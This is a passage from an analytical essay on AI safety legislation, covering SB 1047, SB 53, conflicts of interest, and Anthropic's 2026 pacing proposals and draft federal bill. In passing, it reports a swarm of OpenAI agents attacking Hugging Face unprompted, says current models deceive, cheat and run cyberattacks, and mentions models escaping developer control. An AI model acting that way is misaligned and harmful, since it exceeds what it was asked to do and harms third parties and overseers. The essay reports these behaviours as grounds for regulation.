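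Some of the opposition was misleading. Zeff (2025) recalls in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. An earlier version did mention perjury, but only for false statements about covered models, which few start-up founders would have had.

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main objection, nearly the reverse of the investors', was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic uses.

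### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 and helped draft it. On July 19, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sold AI safety tools and had launched publicly three days earlier. The bill would require developers to undergo audits, and Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply data for them, so Hendrycks might profit from a law his organisation had helped write.

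This was a conflict of interest by the Institute of Medicine committee's definition, whatever his motives. Legislators were relying on his organisation's judgment about safety while he held shares that the bill might make more valuable.

Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it took no position on the bill, would never be an auditing company, and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. This answered only the narrowest version of the accusation, because a law that makes developers take safety more seriously could still increase demand for safety products in general. Perhaps for that reason, the company also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. He already had a similar arrangement with Musk's xAI, which he advised for a salary of $1 a year and no shares,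 according to TIME.

Hendrycks's decision to give up the shares impressed supporters. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimated that they were worth about $20 million and cited the decision as a reason for his reputation as incorruptible. If that estimate is roughly right, the decision was a costly signal of sincerity.

No critic seems to have changed sides because of the divestment. Four weeks later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter that still found "substantial problems" with the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto three days later. Neither campaign depended on who owned Gray Swan. Someone who expects a bill to damage American innovation has no reason to view it more favorably because one of its sponsors gave up some shares.

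People who distrusted Hendrycks himself still had reasons to object after he divested. His organisation had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, and he had staked his reputation on the danger being real. He also gave up the shares six days after the article appeared, when keeping them had become a liability. The bill had been before the legislature since February, so divesting in July could not undo any effect the stake might already have had on the text.

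Hendrycks no longer owned any Gray Swan shares after July 25, so anyone who argued that he supported the bill to profit from them had to explain why he had given them up.

### What Anthropic asked for

Accounts of Anthropic's position on SB 1047 conflict. Some describe the company as an opponent that wanted the bill weakened, while Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes it as a supporter. Both descriptions have some basis in letters the company wrote a month apart about different versions of the bill.

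On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, "We will not support the bill as it currently stands." It promised its support only if legislators made all the changes it proposed.

Anthropic's main complaint was about "pre-harm enforcement", which let the state sue a developer over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the best precautions were. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the first attempt to apply it to a product launch uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own protocols and the state to punish them only for failing to publish or follow one, lying about it, or creating an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, courts would consider the quality of the company's protocol in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable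 care.

After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21. Anthropic (2024) placed the new version about halfway between its own proposal and the original. Amodei now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he added that the company was not certain, and he never asked the governor to sign. Anthropic had opposed the July text, sought amendments and got many of them, and it is fair to say that it ended up mildly in favour.

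Amodei wrote that the bill's burden was feasible "for companies like ours" and that smaller companies would be largely exempt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had the kind of protocol the bill required, while some competitors had none, so Anthropic had something to gain from making such protocols compulsory. Yet most of its requests would have made the law lighter for itself and everyone else, including a request that the state be able to raise the computing threshold and so cover fewer models. This looks more like ordinary lobbying by a company that expects to be regulated than an attempt to shut out rivals.

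### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency about safety practices, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of cost. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they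 use internally. The penalty for each violation can reach $1 million.

| | Anthropic's requests, July 2024 | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Up to the company | Up to the company, subject to a duty of reasonable care | Up to the company, within a list of topics |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
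| Specialised regulator | None | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Compulsory outside audits | Not mentioned | Every year | None |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | None | Required | None |
| Effect of a poor plan after a catastrophe | Counts against the company in court | Counts against the company in court | No provision |

SB 53 is much closer to what Anthropic had requested than SB 1047 was, except in the last row, which covers the part of Anthropic's proposal most likely to cost a developer serious money. Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 goes beyond transparency by penalising a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it does not penalise one for having a poor framework. Anthropic still endorsed the bill, praising its reliance on disclosure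 instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic got what it wanted by lobbying. The governor had vetoed the stronger bill, a working group favoured transparency, and the legislator wanted a bill the governor would sign, so much the same law could have passed without the lobbying.

Three advocacy groups again formally sponsored the bill, with the Secure AI Project replacing Hendrycks's organisation. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists dozens of supporters, including the California Democratic Party, the state's labour federation, several AI safety organisations and the University of California. The university had a material interest, because the law begins planning for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to be placed within the university if possible. The opponents were mostly trade associations. Anthropic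 was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it".

Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar, one of the working group's leaders, will join it as chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he expected the job when he helped write the report, but a disclosure form would not have revealed this later interest.

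### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay based on a talk he gave in Berkeley. Its central image, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, is of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark thought AI could become extremely powerful and dangerous, and that companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's fears.

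David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, replied on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. He said Anthropic would have preferred a national standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not produced one. (In 2026 the company published a draft federal bill.) In a longer statement later that month, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the largest developers.

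Sacks had interests too. 404 Media remarked that complaints about self-serving regulation would be more compelling from someone other than Sacks and Musk, who had found a better way to influence policy by working for the president. *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI* (Haider, 2026) reports that Sacks has since said he sold his stakes in xAI and the chip company Groq to avoid conflicts. But his investments do not show that his accusation is false, and the same is true of Anthropic's revenue and its warnings.

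The weakest part of the charge is the claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for SB 53. Wiener had been working on such laws since early 2024, and that July Anthropic told legislators that it would not support his earlier bill without changes. He introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. Anthropic endorsed it in September, shortly before the final votes. The endorsement probably helped, since legislators could then say that a frontier developer accepted the rules, but other people had written and promoted the bill.

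Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires a critic to show that policy moved away from the public interest. Sacks claimed the laws damaged start-ups. Any such damage depends on whom the laws cover and what compliance costs.

### Small firms and the cost of compliance

Neither bill would have applied to a thirty-person company worried about hiring testers and lawyers, unless it paid for one of the world's largest training runs. SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both the computing and the cost threshold, so cheaper hardware would not gradually have brought small firms under it. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's supporters, said that most start-ups would have few or no new duties, which was correct based on the bill's text.

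Under SB 53, a developer that passes the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short description of each new model, report serious incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risks and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The $1 million penalties apply only to large developers.

Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many of them build products on models that larger companies release openly. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take precautions over modified copies of its model, which might have made companies such as Meta more reluctant to release them. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models. The concern about open models was a better argument than the rumour about jail, though it also served Meta's interests. It is much weaker against SB 53, which mostly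 requires disclosure.

Compliance costs are harder to estimate. The fiscal estimate in the Senate analysis of SB 53 covers state spending, including about $2 million a year for California's Department of Justice, but not companies' costs. The bill's sponsors called the requirements minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. In 2024 Anthropic described its own safety policy as a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training. Both the sponsors and Anthropic wanted some kind of legislation, so their assurances deserve some skepticism.

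SB 53 may slightly favour the largest developers over a company that has just become large enough to challenge them. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.05 percent for one earning $10 billion. The law does not favour the largest developers over the small start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

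Exempting small companies also means accepting any danger they create. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. If Anthropic had wanted only to burden its weaker rivals, a law without these exemptions would have served it better.

### Influence before there is a bill

A stronger version of the capture charge concerns the kind of regulation that legislators consider. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each new model for dangerous capabilities and promises stricter precautions if the model has them. Other developers adopted similar frameworks, which SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 now requires. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

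Wei and colleagues heard this worry in interviews in January and February 2024, before either bill had reached a vote. Their interviewees included two current or former congressional staff members, five academics and researchers, six people from American civil society and four from European or British organisations. Some feared that company policies such as Anthropic's would set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staff member suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law because it would have to spend little more, while its competitors would have to catch up.

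The study counted how many interviews identified each channel of industry influence as important:

- Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of 17.
- Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13.
- Influence through academia, for example by funding research, came up in 10.
- Managing information, mostly by withholding it, came up in nine.
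- The prestige of technical experts and executives came up in seven, as did influence through the media.

These figures measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy, and the researchers had given the experts a list of possible channels to choose from. The results also reflect when the interviews took place. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. One expert dismissed the idea because AI developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, which is no longer a good reason. Another thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars, an argument that has held up better.

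The interviewees mainly feared weak regulation, and later work is consistent with that fear. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that matched patterns of capture. The most common kinds included claims that regulation stifles innovation and attempts to get around existing laws. The sample can't show how common each tactic is outside the events that journalists chose to cover, but it contains little sign of an industry seeking regulation.

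### Safety as a way to avoid regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety work can help companies escape binding law. It borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that avoid existing laws and efforts to change future ones, and places safety evaluations in the second group. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, which makes voluntary frameworks look sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as young, which makes it seem too early for firm rules. More research then adds to the tests' prestige, and lawmakers can put off legislation. The paper does not claim that the tests are useless or that everyone who promotes them is insincere.

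One of their examples is Amodei's August letter, in which he cited the newness of the field as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The full letter supports the theory less than this quotation does, because Amodei also argued that the same uncertainty was a reason to push companies to invest in safety, and he concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Anthropic's July letter fits the theory better, because in it the company used the immaturity of the science to argue against a new regulator and against letting the state judge the content of safety plans.

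The theory also fits parts of SB 53. According to an Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, after the auditing industry had time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits, and large developers need only explain how they use outside assessors. They must follow their published frameworks, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But a developer can replace its promise with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

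## Anthropic's 2026 proposals to slow AI and its draft federal bill

In 2026 Anthropic went beyond SB 53 and asked for rules that no company could rewrite for itself. It wanted mandatory tests, a government power to block dangerous models and, by September, slower progress across the industry. By then it was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics thought it wanted far too much regulation, while others thought it was quietly asking for too little.

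### From disclosure to compulsory testing

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the worst risks. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious cybersecurity risks, had ended that uncertainty.

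Amodei wanted AI regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, which it certifies. Either a government agency or private evaluators under government inspection would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

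Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company urged Congress the same month not to override state AI laws unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked for much lighter rules in SB 1047. Amodei attributes the shift to changed evidence. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic changed too, from a company that heavy rules might have crippled into one that could easily afford them. Either explanation would account for the new position, so the shift alone is weak evidence of the company's motives.

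### The call to slow down

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei still thought in January that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He reversed himself on September 12, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons.

One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which Amodei believed had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

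He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. Amodei believed that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would give outside assessors access close to that of an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
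2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in their way.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other complied.

The last step combined pressure on China with an offer. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the pressure as export controls on chips, tighter security at American laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The offer was a deal to test models before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and ban dangerous uses such as designing biological weapons. A crackdown on distillation would also protect American developers, including Anthropic, from cheaper imitators.

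Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and its AI business, backed the essay on the day it appeared. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that support for a global slowdown was growing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that President Trump dismissed calls for regulation and that congressional Republicans followed his lead. David Sacks had already made the sceptics' main argument in 2025, when he alleged regulatory capture.

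Support from Altman and Musk counts against the idea that Amodei designed the plan to help Anthropic alone, since the same limits would apply to their companies. It does not answer Sacks's complaint about newcomers, because three leading developers could all gain from a rule that made it harder for a fourth to catch them. Praising the essay also committed Altman and Musk to very little, because Amodei's plan bound only Anthropic. Puel thought even Anthropic's commitments were modest, though no AI laboratory had previously taken such steps without waiting for others.

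### Amodei's case for being in front

Amodei argues that Anthropic can fear AI and still build it because its success makes AI safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, describes how this works in hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, and those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He says that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

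Amodei denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also admits a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company can pull the others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly but well enough, and says it has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

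In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, doubts that Anthropic needs to be first. He points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others when it isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its caution. Because he believes even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, he thinks the added caution doesn't make up for the added speed. He agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice.

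The Race to the Top resembles Charlie Wilson's claim that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, and vice versa. Outsiders would have difficulty testing the theory because almost any commercial decision fits it, since growth increases Anthropic's influence and restraint sets an example. Amodei does say the company would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself, with billions of dollars at stake.

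### What Anthropic stood to gain

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a regular critic of manifestos by technology executives, agreed with Amodei that competition for money makes AI more dangerous. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. It was beating OpenAI, had made a profit two quarters in a row, and was preparing to list its shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and thought Amodei in particular already had too much power.

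A slower race could benefit a company in this position by letting it sell its best model for longer before a better one appeared and spend less on trying to stay ahead. A reputation for caution might also attract customers, recruits and investors. But anyone who buys shares in a fast-growing AI company expects better models to keep coming, and a slowdown would delay them.

Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by late November, after an initial sale at $83 each. Along with the November essay, the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement.

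One morning's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but the announcement is hard to treat as a costly signal because investors, who had the most to lose from the delay, seem not to have minded it. They may have thought the delay trivial, or they may equally have thought it made a law slowing everyone more likely. The value of such a law to Anthropic would depend on how legislators write it.

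### A speed limit compared with a ceiling

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer's best model scores 112 points on a capability measure and a follower's best model scores 100. Each company gains 2 points a month, so the follower is six months behind. Congress is considering two laws. A speed limit would limit each company to gaining 1 point a month. A ceiling would let companies improve at any pace until they reached 120 points, then bar further gains until safety methods had improved.

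| | Speed limit: leader / follower | Gap | Ceiling: leader / follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 112 / 100 | 12 | 112 / 100 | 12 |
| After 4 months | 116 / 104 | 12 | 120 / 108 | 12 |
| After 10 months | 122 / 110 | 12 | 120 / 120 | 0 |
| After 12 months | 124 / 112 | 12 | 120 / 120 | 0 |

The speed limit preserves the leader's advantage and even increases it when measured in time, because the follower now needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present score. Under the ceiling, the leader has to stop after four months while the follower catches up. If Congress lifted the ceiling after a year, the two would restart from the same position, apart from whatever the leader had learned while it waited.

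A small change to the speed limit, applying it only to models above 112 points, would alter the result. The follower could keep its old speed for six months, reaching 112 points while the leader reached 118. That 6-point gap equals six months at the new pace, so the leader would keep its advantage in time but not extend it. Amodei's waiting period is closer to this version, since it covers new frontier models and would not slow a company well behind the frontier.

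The comparison also depends on what would have happened without a law. Suppose AI-assisted research were about to raise the leader's pace to 3 points a month while the follower stayed at 2. After a year without a law, the leader would have 148 points and the follower 124, a gap of 24. The original speed limit would hold the gap at 12, so the leader would give up half the lead it could have had. If Amodei is right that self-improvement has begun, and if it favours whoever is ahead, then a speed limit could be a real sacrifice for Anthropic. If everyone's research speeds up equally, the limit mostly protects the leader's position.

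In September Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which fits the speed limit but not the ceiling. In November he called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, and a ceiling would pause whichever developer reached it first. He also has reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits to oppose a ceiling, since it would delay medical advances and let authoritarian states catch up along with American competitors. His preference for pacing is therefore weak evidence of a bootlegger's motive. Opposing a ceiling that China had also accepted and that allowed medical uses would be stronger evidence.

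The example's six-month lead is probably generous. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic intends to reach the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research, but that this lead may be less than a month. At 2 points a month, that would be a gap of less than 2 points. The choice between a speed limit and a ceiling would then matter much less to Anthropic than to the leader in the example.

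### Agreements between competitors

Amodei's second step raises a problem under competition law. He says only that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to hold back better products are likely to violate it.

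Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that private parties cannot excuse such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Companies might also use a public purpose as cover, and there is a precedent for that worry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a cooperative programme on air pollution to delay the equipment that would reduce it. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

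An antitrust exemption from Congress would let frontier developers coordinate through agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid. The best argument for one is that a company that slows down much by itself loses ground to its competitors. In the example above, a leader that stopped alone for six weeks would give up 3 points of progress, a quarter of its lead. Anthropic's behaviour fits this reasoning, since it accepted a 14-day wait on its own but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone.

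But executives who may lawfully agree on when to release a model can also agree, in effect, to keep selling an old one at a high price. They could set safety standards that suit their own methods and are hard for a newcomer to meet. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the companies had motives besides safety, especially if the evidence was confidential. This part of the plan comes closest to what Karpf fears, because the companies would make the decisions instead of advising on them.

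The danger depends mainly on who sets the limit. If Congress fixed a waiting period and each developer obeyed it separately, competitors would not be making an agreement and would need no exemption. If companies negotiated the limit and the government only permitted it, they would hold public power over an industry in which they had an enormous stake. An exemption between the two could require a regulator to attend the talks and approve the terms, exclude prices from discussion and expire after a few years. The November essay moved towards legislation, which avoids much of the problem. Developers might still want an exemption to coordinate before a law passed, or to share safety findings that are also commercially valuable.

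### The leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," but many AI safety advocates were furious.

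They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had circulated as a draft in June and introduced in Congress in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June version would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

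Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's text much weaker still in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a post that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and disputes. Cimino said the company had put its June framework into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see it in that form. He added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the pacing ideas were too new to include. Mowshowitz replied that circulating a bill shows what a company would accept, and that Anthropic seemed willing to accept very little.

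According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

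Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California law, and that companies would remain liable for smaller harms. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 uses the figures to define which risks a developer has to plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can act. The government could not use this procedure against a model that was likely to kill 40 people. The draft also requires an imminent risk, where SB 53 refers to a "material" one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model had a 5 percent chance of helping someone kill a million people within three years. The expected toll would be 50,000 deaths, but a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

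Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks they were always a compromise between worried people and the industry, and that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face have strengthened the case for lower thresholds.

Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

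Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so strict that nobody could ever use the power. He compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace safety, officials can obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He argued that the government should take a dangerous model offline before debating the decision.

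Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously. He says the government's earlier ad hoc intervention over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model was terrible, but concludes that the government needs a formal power that companies can challenge quickly in court.

The draft would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, and both bills leave state laws on child safety in place. Anthropic's draft went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

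Anthropic conceded the most on whether federal law should override state AI safety laws. Cimino said the company had believed since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard could justify doing so, and that any override should be "scalpel-like". He noted that federal law already displaces state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The draft left room for state whistleblower laws and for lawsuits under state common law, and it resolved ambiguities in the states' favour. But Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut its models down. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation at either the state or the federal level.

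The draft would also have let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assessed, a problem for their independence. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe, so only Congress could update the rules, even though Anthropic's own executives say everything in the field is speeding up. But he thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have displaced.

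Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself from a capricious government that had already targeted it. That seems right, and it is a different motive from the one Sacks alleged. A developer that wanted to burden its rivals would have little use for a law that the government could hardly enforce against anyone. Anthropic's fear of arbitrary power was reasonable, and Amodei had raised it openly in June. But a legislator who wanted to guard against both a reckless company and a vindictive official would have told the judge to weigh the harm on each side. Anthropic's draft listed the harms of acting but not those of doing nothing. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

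### The five principles

Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the November elections by the time Amodei published his second pacing essay. They would take control in January, and their leaders wanted an AI bill. Stanton reports that Amodei now warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, a complaint Karpf had made about his first essay.

Amodei proposed that a federal law include at least five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the release of models that fail on safety. He also took a clearer position on the disputed parts of the draft bill. He said that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.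 Mowshowitz, who had called the October draft unacceptable, strongly agreed on both points.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private evaluators under government inspection | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Compulsory outside testing, plus embedded evaluators |
| Stopping a model | Government may block or reverse a release | A court may block it if the risk is imminent and very large | Delay or block a release on safety grounds |
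| State safety laws | Override only with a rigorous federal law | Override laws on frontier AI | Federal law mainly a minimum |
| AI that improves AI | Test for the risk | Some provisions on automated research | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days |

Anthropic's public position was thus fairly strict in June and stricter in November, but the text it gave lawmakers privately in between was weaker than either. A week after the November essay, Amodei answered a critic in a long post on X, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) translated. According to its *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he admitted that the company should not have presented the draft as a complete bill and that the draft's preemption clause was too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He said that since SB 1047 the company had pragmatically sought the strictest rules that were politically achievable,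 and complained that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates attacked it for this.

### Too much regulation or too little

Sacks and Mowshowitz could both be right, because a company might want rules that raise its competitors' costs and also want to keep the government from enforcing those rules against itself. Criticism from both sides therefore does not show that Anthropic has found a sensible middle position.

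Sacks's charge would need evidence that Anthropic's proposals hold back newcomers. It would gain support if Anthropic asked for a computing threshold low enough to cover small firms, opposed exemptions for them, or backed tests that only a very large safety team could pass. There is little sign of this so far. The June framework applied only to models above a threshold, and the October draft's self-certified evaluators would have competed for business by offering cheap, undemanding audits, as the lawyer Charlie Bullock warned in a comment Hashim quotes. Such audits would be a poor safeguard, but they would do little to keep small firms out. The speed limit deserves more suspicion, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to obey it just when it was ready to overtake the leader.

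The October draft is already evidence for the charge that Anthropic asks for too little, and Amodei's appeal to pragmatism explains only part of the draft's weakness. Political limits could explain why it was weaker than his essays, but they do not so easily explain why it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced three months earlier. Cimino could reply that an introduced bill is a long way from becoming law, and that a bill with more protection for developers might have won more votes. To support that defense, Anthropic would have to show that some members of Congress had asked for the court procedure or the limits on states, and that it had not added them for its own benefit.

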